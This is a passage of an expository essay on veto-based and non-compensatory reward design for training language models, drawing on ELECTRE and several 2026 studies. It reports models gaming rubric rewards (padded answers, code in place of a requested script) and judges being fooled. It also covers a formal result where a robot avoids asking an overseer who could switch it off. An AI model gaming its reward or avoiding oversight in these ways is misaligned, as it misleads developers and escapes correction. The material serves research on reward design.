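Comparing each policy with a fixed profile would avoid the long list and the cycles. The developer could use ELECTRE TRI's credibility index as a reward at the end of each task. But once a veto has reduced credibility to zero, small improvements may leave it there. With the earlier settings, assistant X's credibility against the release profile stays at zero until its safety score exceeds 4.5, so raising the score from 3 to 4 has no effect. An agent with poor safety would get no signal that it was improving. The developer could add a separate reward for safety until the veto no longer applies, which would be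 close to thresholded lexicographic learning.

ELECTRE fits more naturally after training than during it. Van Moffaert and Nowé's *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* builds dominance into learning to find many undominated policies. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) trains a single network to produce different trade-offs, from which a person can choose. ELECTRE I could reduce such a collection to a shortlist. This would be less practical for large language models because training many versions is inefficient, as Kong, Yang and colleagues point out in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization* (2025).

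Published attempts to train an agent with an outranking relation are hard to find. Nematollahi, Guitouni and colleagues (2026) combine multi-criteria analysis with reinforcement learning for staff planning in *Multi-attribute utility Deep Reinforcement Learning method for Sequential Multi-Criteria Decision problems*, but they use multi-attribute utility, which belongs to the value-function tradition.

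## Vetoes and joint requirements in language-model rewards

Training with ELECTRE's pairwise comparisons is difficult, but developers can use a veto without them. A veto can reduce the reward to zero if an answer fails an important enough requirement, whatever the answer's other qualities. In 2026 several research groups trained models with rewards of this kind, and some measured the effect of replacing a sum with a veto.

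### Turning a checklist into a number

No program can check whether medical advice is good, so developers often write a rubric, a checklist of criteria for each prompt. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the usual reward is the weighted share:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise. Criteria that describe bad behaviour have negative weights. Results below 0 are set to 0, and results above 1 are set to 1.

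*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the example of a user who has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria, including listing urgent warning signs, with a weight of 10, and describing whiplash as a common injury, with a weight of 7. An answer that leaves out the warning signs can therefore recover most of the loss by mentioning whiplash.

The researchers used such sums to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with GRPO. They then measured rubric coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a set of health questions. Rubric coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each question, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not used for the training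 rewards, scored both.

Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the emergency referral in a long answer.

The incentive could be detected before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recomputed the rewards on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, while a harmless paraphrase changed it by about one point.

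### Groups that must hold together

Their alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups before training. Each group covers one part of a good answer and counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

$I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $\tilde w_k$ is the sum of the absolute values of their weights. The variable $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$, which for a negative criterion means avoiding the behaviour it describes.

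Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model's answer complies with criterion $i$. Under the sum, raising $p_i$ always increases the expected reward at the same rate. With groups, and assuming that the criteria are independent, the rate is

$$\frac{\tilde w_k}{W} \prod_{j \ne i} p_j$$

where $W$ is the rubric's total weight and the product covers the other criteria in the group.

Suppose a group has three criteria with a weight of 1 each, and the model meets two easy ones 90% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time. Before dividing by the rubric's total weight, the sum gives a rate of 1 for each criterion. The group gives 3 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.54 for each easy criterion and 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.43 for the hard one, so the model gains most by improving on the hard one. But if the model rarely meets any of the three, all the rates are close to zero.

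ProRubric also has a language model rewrite each group of criteria as a short description that ends with a failure clause. The clause names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the group fail whatever else the answer contains. This can cover faults that the original criteria missed. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test to an answer raised the ordinary reward by 0.3 points but lowered ProRubric's by 5.8.

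The table shows the medical results for the 4B model, averaged over three training runs for each reward.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with critical criteria weighted three times as heavily | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with a lower limit on answer length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
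| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

ProRubric did better than the sum on both measures, but recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the sum had lost. The pattern was the same for an 8B model, whose appropriateness was 62.5 before training, 29.5 after training with the sum and 45.8 after training with ProRubric.

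One reason for the remaining loss is that ProRubric still adds up the group scores. For the car accident, the weights are 59 for recognising the emergency, 118 for possible causes, 36 for medical tests and 20 for clear communication. An answer that passes only the groups on causes and tests scores 0.66. An answer that clearly sends the user to urgent care but fails those two groups scores 0.34. A failure clause cancels only its own group, so it is a much weaker veto than one that cancels the whole reward.

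### How much of the damage came from adding

The researchers tested several other explanations for the drop in appropriateness. Shortening the answers by 42% barely helped, and giving critical criteria more weight didn't help much either. They also tried a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its untrained version. With the summed reward, a small penalty left appropriateness at 26 to 28. A large one raised it to 49.3, but coverage fell to 28.4 because the model had learned little. ProRubric with a moderate penalty reached 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage.

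The effect also remained when two different judge models compared pairs of answers without seeing any rubric. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer over that of the model trained on the sum in 66% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. When the comparison was with ProRubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in only 33% of pairs, but GPT-5.6-luna still did so in 80%.

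This is good evidence that adding up many small criteria caused much of the damage, but it doesn't show that the remedy has to be non-compensatory. For the "one overall score" in the table, the judge read the whole checklist and rated the answer from 1 to 10. Such a rating can let strengths make up for weaknesses, yet the result was as good as ProRubric's. Partial credit within groups also worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit. In each of the successful versions, no small criterion adds a fixed amount to the score on its own.

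The content of the rubric mattered too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that Mahmoud and colleagues had already found that rubric training could make answers worse, and had blamed rubrics that leave out important faults. Its own results partly support that explanation. Adding one criterion to every rubric, that the response should answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking, raised appropriateness under the sum to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did, and under ProRubric to 43.1. The paper doesn't count this criterion as part of its method because it is so close to what the physicians' criteria test.

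Another comparison suggests that high rubric scores are not harmful in themselves. Training the model to imitate a published set of answers, each the highest-scoring of six on its rubric, raised appropriateness to 66.3 and gave about the same coverage as ProRubric. But it lowered the model's score on a medical exam by 5.7 points. Appropriateness seems to suffer when a model is trained to raise an additive score and finds easy ways to do so.

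The effect was smaller outside medicine. The researchers scored answers to 200 prompts in each field on four general criteria, including relevance and avoiding repetition.

| Field | Change with the sum | Change with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In science, grouping the original criteria and rewriting them one by one each recovered at most about three points, while ProRubric, which does both, recovered 7.5. But ProRubric did slightly worse than the sum on a test of research questions where the aim was to cover many topics. A developer who wants a complete list has less reason to stop small items from earning points.

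### Vetoes against known tricks

ProRubric fixes its groups before training, but a model may find new ways to exploit the rubric during training. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds vetoes as these exploits appear. At each step, a judge compares the highest-scoring answer with a reference answer written by GPT-4.1. In one case, a user had asked for a sports broadcast script, but the rubric required only a script, and the model returned Python code. The judge added a criterion requiring a broadcast script, and later answers that failed it received no reward.

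If $V$ is the set of added criteria, the reward is

$$R_{\text{veto}} = R \prod_{r \in V} s_r$$

Li and colleagues used the 7B version of Qwen2.5 to compare this with averaging the added criteria into the ordinary score. Arena-Hard tests answers to difficult user requests, and InfoBench tests whether a model follows detailed instructions.

| Reward | Arena-Hard | InfoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 |
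| Added criteria, averaged in | 3.4 | 80.8 |
| Added criteria as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 |
| Vetoes added without a reference answer | 4.4 | 77.4 |

The vetoes did better than averaging, but the last row shows the risk of basing them on unreliable decisions. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about tricks when it had a reference answer and 67.1% when it didn't. When the vetoes used the decisions made without a reference answer, the InfoBench score fell below that of the original rubric. Li and colleagues warn that a veto amplifies a badly specified constraint.

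The full method also makes vague criteria more precise, for example by asking for at least two named studies instead of "specific studies". With this change alone, it scored 9.3 on Arena-Hard, and with vetoes as well it scored 10.7. The vetoes therefore contributed less to that score than the more precise criteria did.

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, tested vetoes on an image generator. One of its rewards predicted which images people would prefer. The model learned to add garbled text that nobody had requested and to make images photorealistic even when the prompt specified an illustration. A detector looked for these faults, and the veto changed the preference score $z$ to

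$$\bar z = z - v \max(z, 0)$$

where $v$ is 1 if the detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. A faulty image loses any positive preference score, but a clean image gains nothing for being clean. Rewards for following the prompt stay in the total, so they can still make up for the loss.

A judge compared the trained models' images with the original model's, using two different preference models in training:

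| Use of the detector | Win rate, researchers' preference model | Win rate, public preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Extra term in the sum | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| None | 64.2% | 58.1% |

Using the detector as a veto worked much better than using it as an extra term, but leaving it out did just as well overall. The veto did raise clean text's share of the model's wins from 3% to 9%. Averaging the weights of the models trained with and without the veto raised the win rates to 66.0% and 62.6%. Ban and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

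A veto also needs a rule for when it applies, since photorealism is a fault in an illustration but not in a photograph. When the researchers applied the vetoes to every prompt, the win rate fell from 63.5% to 55.9% with their own preference model but hardly changed with the public one.

### Gates that pay for failure

A gate makes part of the reward depend on meeting a requirement. A small mistake in its formula can turn the incentive around.

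*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) gives each step of a model's reasoning seven scores from 0 to 1, including one for logic and one for factual support. If the logic and factual scores are both at least 0.5, the step earns a weighted average of all seven. Otherwise, it earns the lower of those two scores. Training with this reward gave no measurable gain in accuracy over ordinary GRPO. Removing either the logic or the factual score made no clear difference.

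The formula may partly explain the null result. Logic and factual support each have a weight of 0.2. A step that scores 0.5 on both and zero on everything else passes the gate and receives 0.20, while a step that scores 0.49 on both fails and receives 0.49. A step that just passes receives less than one that just fails whenever the passing step's other five scores average below about 0.48. The gate also had little effect on the total reward, because a correct final answer added three points and the average step reward could add at most one. The result is therefore weak evidence against gates in general.

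*EvoIdeator*'s "lexicographic" reward for research ideas has a similar fault, because secondary checks stop counting once an idea passes four primary checks. An idea that goes from passing three primary checks to four gains one point but loses one point for each secondary check it had passed. If it had passed two or more secondary checks, the improvement lowers its reward.

This could have affected many ideas in training, because after one round of revision the trained model's ideas passed an average of about 3.2 primary and 2.6 secondary checks, close to where passing another primary check lowers the reward. The paper attributes the model's weaker results on innovation and length to the priority it gave to scientific rigour. Below four primary checks, however, a secondary check earns as much as a primary one. With so few yes-or-no checks, a weighted sum can produce the intended order. Five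 points for each primary check and one for each secondary check would have been enough, because all four secondary checks together would earn less than one primary check.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images. An answer received zero reward if it failed one essential criterion or only partly met two. Otherwise, its reward was a weighted sum of its scores. Compared with a reward that checked only the final answer, the method raised average scores on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data. But the method also introduced detailed rubrics and new ways of checking them, so the gains can't be attributed to the zero-reward rule.

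Their gate can produce a rank reversal. Before applying it, the method rescales each criterion's scores within the group of answers to the same prompt. The scores run from 0.5 to 1 if every answer reaches a threshold, and from 0 to 1 if any answer falls short. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and an essential criterion and an additional criterion have equal weight.

| Answer | Essential score | Additional score | Reward without C | Reward with C |
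|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0 |

A's essential score becomes 0.5 without C in the group, which passes the gate, but 0.33 with C, which fails. Adding the worst answer therefore reverses the order of the other two, as adding a losing site did in Galway. If the gate were applied to the original scores before stretching them, C would not affect whether A passes.

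### Judges that make mistakes

An error by the judge usually matters more with a veto than with a sum. If the judge wrongly fails one of 30 equally weighted criteria, a sum falls by a thirtieth, but a veto reduces the reward to zero. Yu and colleagues trained a judge that was right on 95.0% of individual criteria, but it judged every criterion correctly for only 87.3% of answers, even though answers had about three criteria each. If a reward multiplied eight verdicts, each 95% accurate and with independent errors, an answer that met all eight criteria would pass only about 66% of the time.

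Judges can also be too lenient. Yu and colleagues' judge gave undeserved credit 18% of the time on answers written to fool it. Training makes such errors more common, because a model that has fooled the judge once can use the same trick again.

The criteria that developers most want as vetoes may be among the hardest to judge. In ProRubric, a second judge reviewed a sample of the cases where the training judge said an answer failed the added criterion about scope and suitability. It found 52% of those verdicts unwarranted for the untrained model's answers. The criterion still helped as one item among many, but as a veto on the whole reward it would have rejected many good answers.

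Joint requirements can also penalise a minor omission as heavily as a serious one. In the car accident rubric, the group on recognising the emergency fails if the answer doesn't tell the user to avoid eating and drinking. An answer that omits this but sends the user straight to hospital gets no more credit from the group than one that presents the injury as harmless. A developer could reserve the joint requirement for the referral and give separate credit for the advice about eating and drinking.

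### Too many zeros

GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so it gets no training signal when all eight answers receive zero. One experiment put a whole medical rubric into a single all-or-nothing group, and in about two-thirds of the sets, every answer received the same reward. Appropriateness stayed at ProRubric's level, but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5. Partial credit easily remedies this, with almost no loss in ProRubric's performance.

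In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in training agents to use tools safely. They scored tool choice, tool inputs, the final response and helpfulness separately, and averaged the four scores to get the reward. If the agent broke a strict rule in one of these areas, they penalized its score there. They compared this with a simpler reward that multiplied yes-or-no checks. For example, an agent given a harmful request earned a point only if it refused and used no tools.

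On Qwen3-8B, the average risk score across four safety tests fell from 52.7 to 15.9 with the averaged reward and to 24.2 with the multiplied one. On GLM-4.7-Flash, training with the multiplied reward left the agent unable to use tools, while the averaged reward kept that ability and lowered risk from 37.1 to 28.2. The two rewards used different checks, and a reward from a separate safety model failed on GLM-4.7-Flash in the same way, so multiplication may not have caused the failure. With the averaged reward, which a single violation can't cancel, Loye and colleagues got safer agents on both models.

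### A veto without incomparability

These methods work similarly to ELECTRE but seem to have developed separately. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites a book on checklists by the surgeon Atul Gawande for the idea that some requirements must be met jointly. Zhang and colleagues call one of their rules "non-compensatory" but cite no research on outranking.

The main difference is that a veto in ELECTRE I only stops one option from being ranked above another, while a veto in a reward can push that option below the others. In ELECTRE I, the safety veto left assistants X and Y incomparable, and X still outranked Z. If a reward instead drops to zero for any safety score below 5, X gets 0 and falls below Y and Z, which keep their weighted sums of 6.8 and 5.7. Training will then push the model away from everything X did, including what it did well.

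Multiplying vetoes also gives equal scores to answers that fail for different reasons. If one answer gives dangerous advice and another is in the wrong language, both get zero, and the developer can't see from the scores that someone needs to decide which failure is worse. ELECTRE I could leave the two answers incomparable, which would show the developer that this decision is needed.

A fixed requirement has one advantage over ELECTRE I's veto. As with the profiles in ELECTRE TRI, other answers can't affect whether an answer passes, provided the developer doesn't rescale the scores within each group.

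Developers can also use a veto after training to limit a judge's decisions. Zhang and colleagues generated several answers to each question and took the most common one as the default. For questions about documents, the answer the judge scored highest could replace the default only if it appeared word for word in the documents and the default didn't. If neither appeared, a newly derived answer that did appear word for word could be used instead.

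On 300 such questions, this rule gave an exactly correct answer 17.3% of the time, compared with 15.7% for the judge alone and 15.3% for the most common answer. In a separate test on 30 questions, it replaced the default eight times and never replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Part of the gain may come from the newly derived answers, which the other methods could not choose. The rule can also reject a correct answer that paraphrases the documents.

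## Learning from raters who may call two answers incomparable

Besides rubrics, developers use human comparisons to reward language models. They show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the picks. A rater who can't rank the two answers usually has to pick one anyway, and the data then don't record that the rater found them incomparable.

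### From picks to a reward

Developers usually connect picks to rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $r(a)$ is the reward of answer $a$, the probability that a rater picks $a$ over $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

The predicted probability $P$ that a rater picks one answer over another depends only on the gap between their rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the picked answer leads by 1 and 95% when it leads by 3. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe the standard procedure in *LEMUR*. The developer adjusts the reward model to minimise the sum of $-\log P$ over all the picks, then trains the agent to increase the learned reward.

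A model that gives each answer a single number can represent a split vote only as a small difference in reward. If raters pick X over Y 55 times out of 100, the fitted difference is 0.2, whether the raters think the two answers are nearly equal, disagree about how much safety matters, or each find the choice impossible and pick at random.

Some researchers have let raters do more than pick the better option. According to *Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Drago, Bianconi and colleagues, 2026), Christiano and colleagues' influential 2017 study split a tie evenly between the two options and discarded pairs the rater could not compare.

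Another problem arises when raters judge by different criteria and the data don't record which. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2024 that Bradley-Terry learning then in effect combines the raters' preferences by the Borda count. As with PROMETHEE II, the order of two answers might therefore depend on which other answers the raters saw.

### Rational raters who seem inconsistent

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, work out what happens when a rational person with two objectives has to pick between incomparable options. They assume that the person adds up the objectives with a weight that varies a little from one choice to the next. Suppose $x$ leads $y$ by $a$ on the first objective and by $b$ on the second, where a negative lead means that $x$ is behind. If the weight on the first objective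 has mean $t$ and standard deviation $\tau$, then

$$P(x \succ y) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{t\,a + (1-t)\,b}{\tau\,|a-b|}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Assistant X scores 3 higher than assistant Y on helpfulness and 5 lower on safety. If these are the only objectives, the rater picks X whenever the weight on helpfulness exceeds 0.625. If that weight averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the rater picks X about 31% of the time and Y the rest. The same rater always picks Y over assistant Z, whatever the weight, because Y is better on both objectives.

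If we assume a single utility, this rater seems to make mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues call such a rater bounded-rational, meaning rational within the limits of their time and attention. A Bradley-Terry model would score Y about 0.8 higher than X, the same gap it would give for two similar assistants and a careless rater.

The difference matters in a game that Benavoli and colleagues use to study human oversight. A robot can act at once, do nothing or ask a person who may switch it off. If the person is fully rational, asking is never worse than the alternatives. But if the person makes mistakes and the robot is certain of their preferences, the robot does better by not asking. Forced choices can therefore give a robot a reason to avoid supervision by someone who is in fact rational. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the person may call options incomparable, asking is again never dominated.

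They conclude that current alignment practice is "flawed from the start", which is a stronger claim than the result supports. "Never dominated" is a weak guarantee, since asking may be incomparable with acting at once. A robot that models its own uncertainty may also ask, even if it learned from forced choices. In 1,000 simulations with noisy preferences, the robot that kept only one best estimate never asked, while three versions that tracked uncertainty sometimes did.

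### Four labels instead of two

Drago and colleagues published a method in July 2026 that lets a rater say that the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equal or the two are incomparable. It learns a separate reward for each of $d$ objectives. Let $\delta_i$ be the first option's lead on objective $i$ and $\bar\delta$ the average lead. Each label gets a score:

| Label | Score |
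|---|---|
| First is better | $\bar\delta/2$ |
| Second is better | $-\bar\delta/2$ |
| Equal | $\alpha$ |
| Incomparable | $\sqrt{\sum_i (\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2} + \beta$ |

The probability of a label is $e$ raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of $e$ raised to the power of each of the four labels' scores. The method learns $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the data. The score for "incomparable" grows when the leads differ from one another, for example when one option is more helpful but less safe.

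With one objective, the single lead equals the average, so the spread is zero. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are also set to minus infinity, the last two labels have zero probability and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

The next table gives the probabilities for two objectives with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

| Leads on helpfulness and safety | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
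|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −5 (X against Y) | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 98% |
| 0 and 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 5 and 5 | 76% | 0.5% | 17% | 6% |
| 1 and 9 | 4% | 0.03% | 0.9% | 95% |

The last row is wrong. The first option is better on both objectives, yet the model predicts that the rater will call the pair incomparable, because the score measures how much the leads differ but not their signs. In a revised version, Drago and colleagues add a parameter that can weaken the "incomparable" score. They prove that this can guarantee sensible answers for dominated options only with two or three objectives. With four, the number of criteria in the running example, a score high enough to indicate a conflict when one option wins on three objectives and loses by the same margin on the fourth also indicates a conflict when an option leads by a lot on one objective and slightly on the rest.

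Training is also harder than with two labels. As one objective improves and another gets worse, the most likely label changes from "incomparable" to "equal" and back. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with this behaviour has a convex training loss, so training may stop at a solution that isn't the best.

They tested the method on simulated raters that drew their labels from the model's own probabilities. In a grid of 25 cells, an agent had to reach one corner, reach the top row and avoid obstacles. With 1,000 labelled pairs, the learned rewards resembled the true ones apart from a constant shift, which doesn't affect comparisons. The divergence between predicted and true label probabilities, which is zero for a perfect match, fell from 0.17 with the least data to 0.04 with the most.

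For comparison, they fitted single-reward models to 2,000 pairs. They trained a Bradley-Terry model without the ties and incomparable pairs, then trained Rao-Kupper, a 1967 extension that allows ties, once without the incomparable pairs and once counting them as ties. Each model learned one mixture of the three objectives, so a developer couldn't use it to find policies with different trade-offs.

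In a simple control problem, the agent received one penalty for being away from a target and another for the effort of moving. With 1,000 labels, the policies found using the learned rewards covered 86% of the region that the best possible policies dominate. With 5,000 labels, they covered 96%. The 95% confidence intervals were ±28 and ±21 percentage points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

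These tests show that the method can recover rewards if raters behave as the model assumes, but they can't show that people behave that way. Drago and colleagues know of no dataset in which people used both "equal" and "incomparable".

Even with perfect labels, the learned objectives may not match the ones the rater had in mind. In the revised version's example with two objectives, the method recovered both almost exactly. With three, it mixed part of the penalty for being near obstacles into the other two rewards. Drago and colleagues prove that this kind of mixing can leave the probability of every label unchanged, so more data of the same kind would not fix it. A developer therefore could not assume that one of the learned rewards measured safety alone.

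Asking about each objective separately avoids that problem. Adikari and colleagues train one reward model per teacher, using only "first" or "second" as labels, and then train a set of policies with different weights on the teachers. In their example, a robot's ordinary operators can judge whether it placed an object correctly, while experts judge the stability of its grip or long-term wear. If the reward models disagree about two policies, the developer can see the conflict even though no teacher used the label "incomparable", but somebody still has to choose a policy from the set.

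### An ensemble that has to agree

Wang argues that current AI agents can't find hard choices without such labels, because they are optimisers, and neither a total score nor a list of undominated options distinguishes equal pairs from incomparable ones. Measuring how undecided a system is doesn't help either, because it may split its probability evenly between two options when they are equal, when they are incomparable or when it lacks information.

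This matters even if experts agree and are certain. Wang imagines experts who all agree that no single set of weights on efficiency and fairness is correct. A system with one fixed set of weights would then find a clear winner in cases that every expert considers hard.

Wang explores a remedy from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incomparable if it is permissible to prefer either one. The agent would contain several reward models with slightly different weights and prefer one option to another only if all the models ranked it higher. Wang has not tested this, but two models are enough to try it on the assistants. Both models give honesty and low cost a weight of 0.2 each.

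| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 5.65 |

Both models put X and Y above Z, but they rank X and Y in opposite orders, so the agent reports a hard choice. The agent also passes the small-improvement test, because raising X's honesty score from 8 to 8.1 adds only 0.02 to each of X's totals, and the models still rank X and Y in opposite orders. Each model's ranking is transitive, so the preferences they share are also transitive, and the agent can't have the cycles that ELECTRE I allows.

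The result depends on the range of weights. If the second model used 0.32 and 0.28, both models would put Y first and the hard choice would disappear. Wang says the weights should reflect "the range of permissible trade-offs" but doesn't explain how to find that range. A developer who couldn't choose between 0.25 and 0.30 for safety now has to decide where the permissible weights end, which may be just as difficult.

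A panel could limit the range of weights by comparing whole assistants, as Bouyssou recommends for ELECTRE. Forced choices might also help. In the model used by Benavoli and colleagues, a rater's picks vary only when the options conflict, and how often they vary depends on how much the weight varies. A developer could repeat some questions to estimate the variation in the weight. But the weights a person uses may not be the ones they would defend, and some changes of mind are mistakes.

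The ensemble can also misclassify equally good options as a hard choice. Suppose the reviewers consider a point of honesty and a point of low cost interchangeable. Two assistants are then equally good if one scores a point higher on honesty, the other scores a point higher on low cost, and they are otherwise the same. But if the reward models weight honesty and cost differently, they will disagree about the two assistants, and the agent will report a hard choice. To prevent this, the developer has to give every model the same exchange rate between those two criteria.

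The ensemble also has no veto. An assistant that scores 0 on safety and 10 on everything else gets 7.0 from the first model and 7.5 from the second, so both rank it above Y. The ensemble allows incomparability but doesn't limit compensation, so a developer who also wanted that limit would have to add a minimum safety score.

When the models disagree, the agent still has to do something. Wang discusses three possibilities:

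- It can ask a person, which takes too long in a moving car and defeats the purpose of handing over the decision.
- It can pick at random, which is fast but weakens any claim that the agent is accountable for its choice. An agent without a memory could also trade its way to a worse option.
- It can revise its own objectives until it has a preference, as Sartre's student might. Wang knows of no technology that does this in the way people do, and warns that an agent able to change its objectives might adopt ones that conflict with ours.

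The developer could also choose one of the reward models as a tie-breaker. Wang wouldn't count that as resolving a hard choice, but the rule is predictable, and the agent could still record that the models disagreed.

### Can raters tell the difference?

Drago and colleagues' method partly answers Wang's complaint because it predicts "equal" and "incomparable" separately, but it has to learn the difference from raters who already understand it.

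People's choices rarely show whether they found two options equal, incomparable or just unclear. Adding a button for "incomparable" assumes that raters can distinguish these cases. Wang doubts that enough of them can, because it takes careful conceptual work that developers could hardly expect from a large population. A small group of trained experts might manage it, but they would not represent the public.

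Psychological experiments partly support both sides. As Drago and colleagues report, Tversky and Shafir found in 1992 that people put off decisions more often when the options conflict. In 2022, Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that people who were allowed to defer a choice were more consistent than people who had to choose. This suggests that letting raters decline would improve the data. But Dhar found in 1997 that people also defer more when options are similarly attractive, so a refusal alone doesn't show that the options are incomparable.

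Raters may not need to know the word "incomparable". Developers could offer a single "no preference" button and follow it with the small-improvement test, showing a slightly better X against the same Y. The improvement has to be large enough to notice, which developers can check by showing the rater both versions of X. This would require extra questions, but only about pairs that the rater couldn't rank.

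### Outranking as a filter for training pairs

A developer could also use an outranking rule to assign the labels. The following construction is an illustration and doesn't come from a published method, although Drago and colleagues mention that ratings on several dimensions could substitute for comparison labels.

1. Raters or a judge model score each answer on several criteria.
2. For every pair, the developer applies the concordance and veto tests of ELECTRE I in both directions.
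3. If one answer outranks the other and not the reverse, the pair enters the training data with that answer as the winner.
4. The developer drops all other pairs and fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to the rest.

With the earlier ELECTRE I settings, X and Y both outrank Z, so the developer keeps the pairs (X, Z) and (Y, Z). The developer drops (X, Y) because X and Y are incomparable.

The fitted model still compares X with Y. If it stores one number for each assistant and is fitted with a standard penalty on large numbers, X and Y get the same reward because each beat Z once. The model then treats them as equal, although the outranking relation left them incomparable.

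Reward models normally learn from features of the answers, so that they can score new ones. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the four scores, and the developer adds half the sum of the squared weights to the training loss as a penalty. The best fit to the two remaining pairs is then:

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Honesty | Low cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weight | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

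These weights give X a reward of 9.0, Y 7.9 and Z 6.6. The model therefore predicts that a rater would pick X over Y about 76% of the time, and training on this reward would favour X, the less safe assistant. A point of helpfulness adds nearly three times as much reward as a point of safety, although the developer gave them equal weight. Nobody chose that ratio, which comes from the penalty and the two pairs that happened to remain.

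A different penalty could put Y first, but for some incomparable pairs, the pairs that the filter keeps determine the order. In the ELECTRE I example with assistant W, X outranks Z and Z outranks W, so the filter keeps both pairs. The veto makes X and W incomparable, but any scalar reward that fits the two kept pairs must rank X above W, despite the five-point gap in safety that triggered the veto.

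The filter also biases the data. When an answer wins on most criteria but is much less safe, the veto removes the pair, even though such pairs could have taught the model to put safety first. The developer could keep them and record the safer answer as the winner, but that is a stronger rule than ELECTRE's veto.

Fitting many reward models to the remaining pairs would preserve more of the original result. If honesty and low cost keep their weights of 0.2, every safety weight below about 0.43 puts both X and Y above Z. Within that range, X ranks above Y until the safety weight reaches 0.275, after which Y ranks above X. An ensemble covering the range would correctly classify X and Y as incomparable, and the panel's votes and vetoes would set the range instead of a guess. The ensemble would still put X above W, because every model that fits the pairs does.

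The filter is therefore more useful for finding difficult pairs than for training a scalar reward. It keeps arbitrary picks on those pairs out of the data, and the developer can show the removed pairs to the panel. If the same veto caused many of the removals, the panel can decide what the model should do in such cases before the reward model extrapolates to them.
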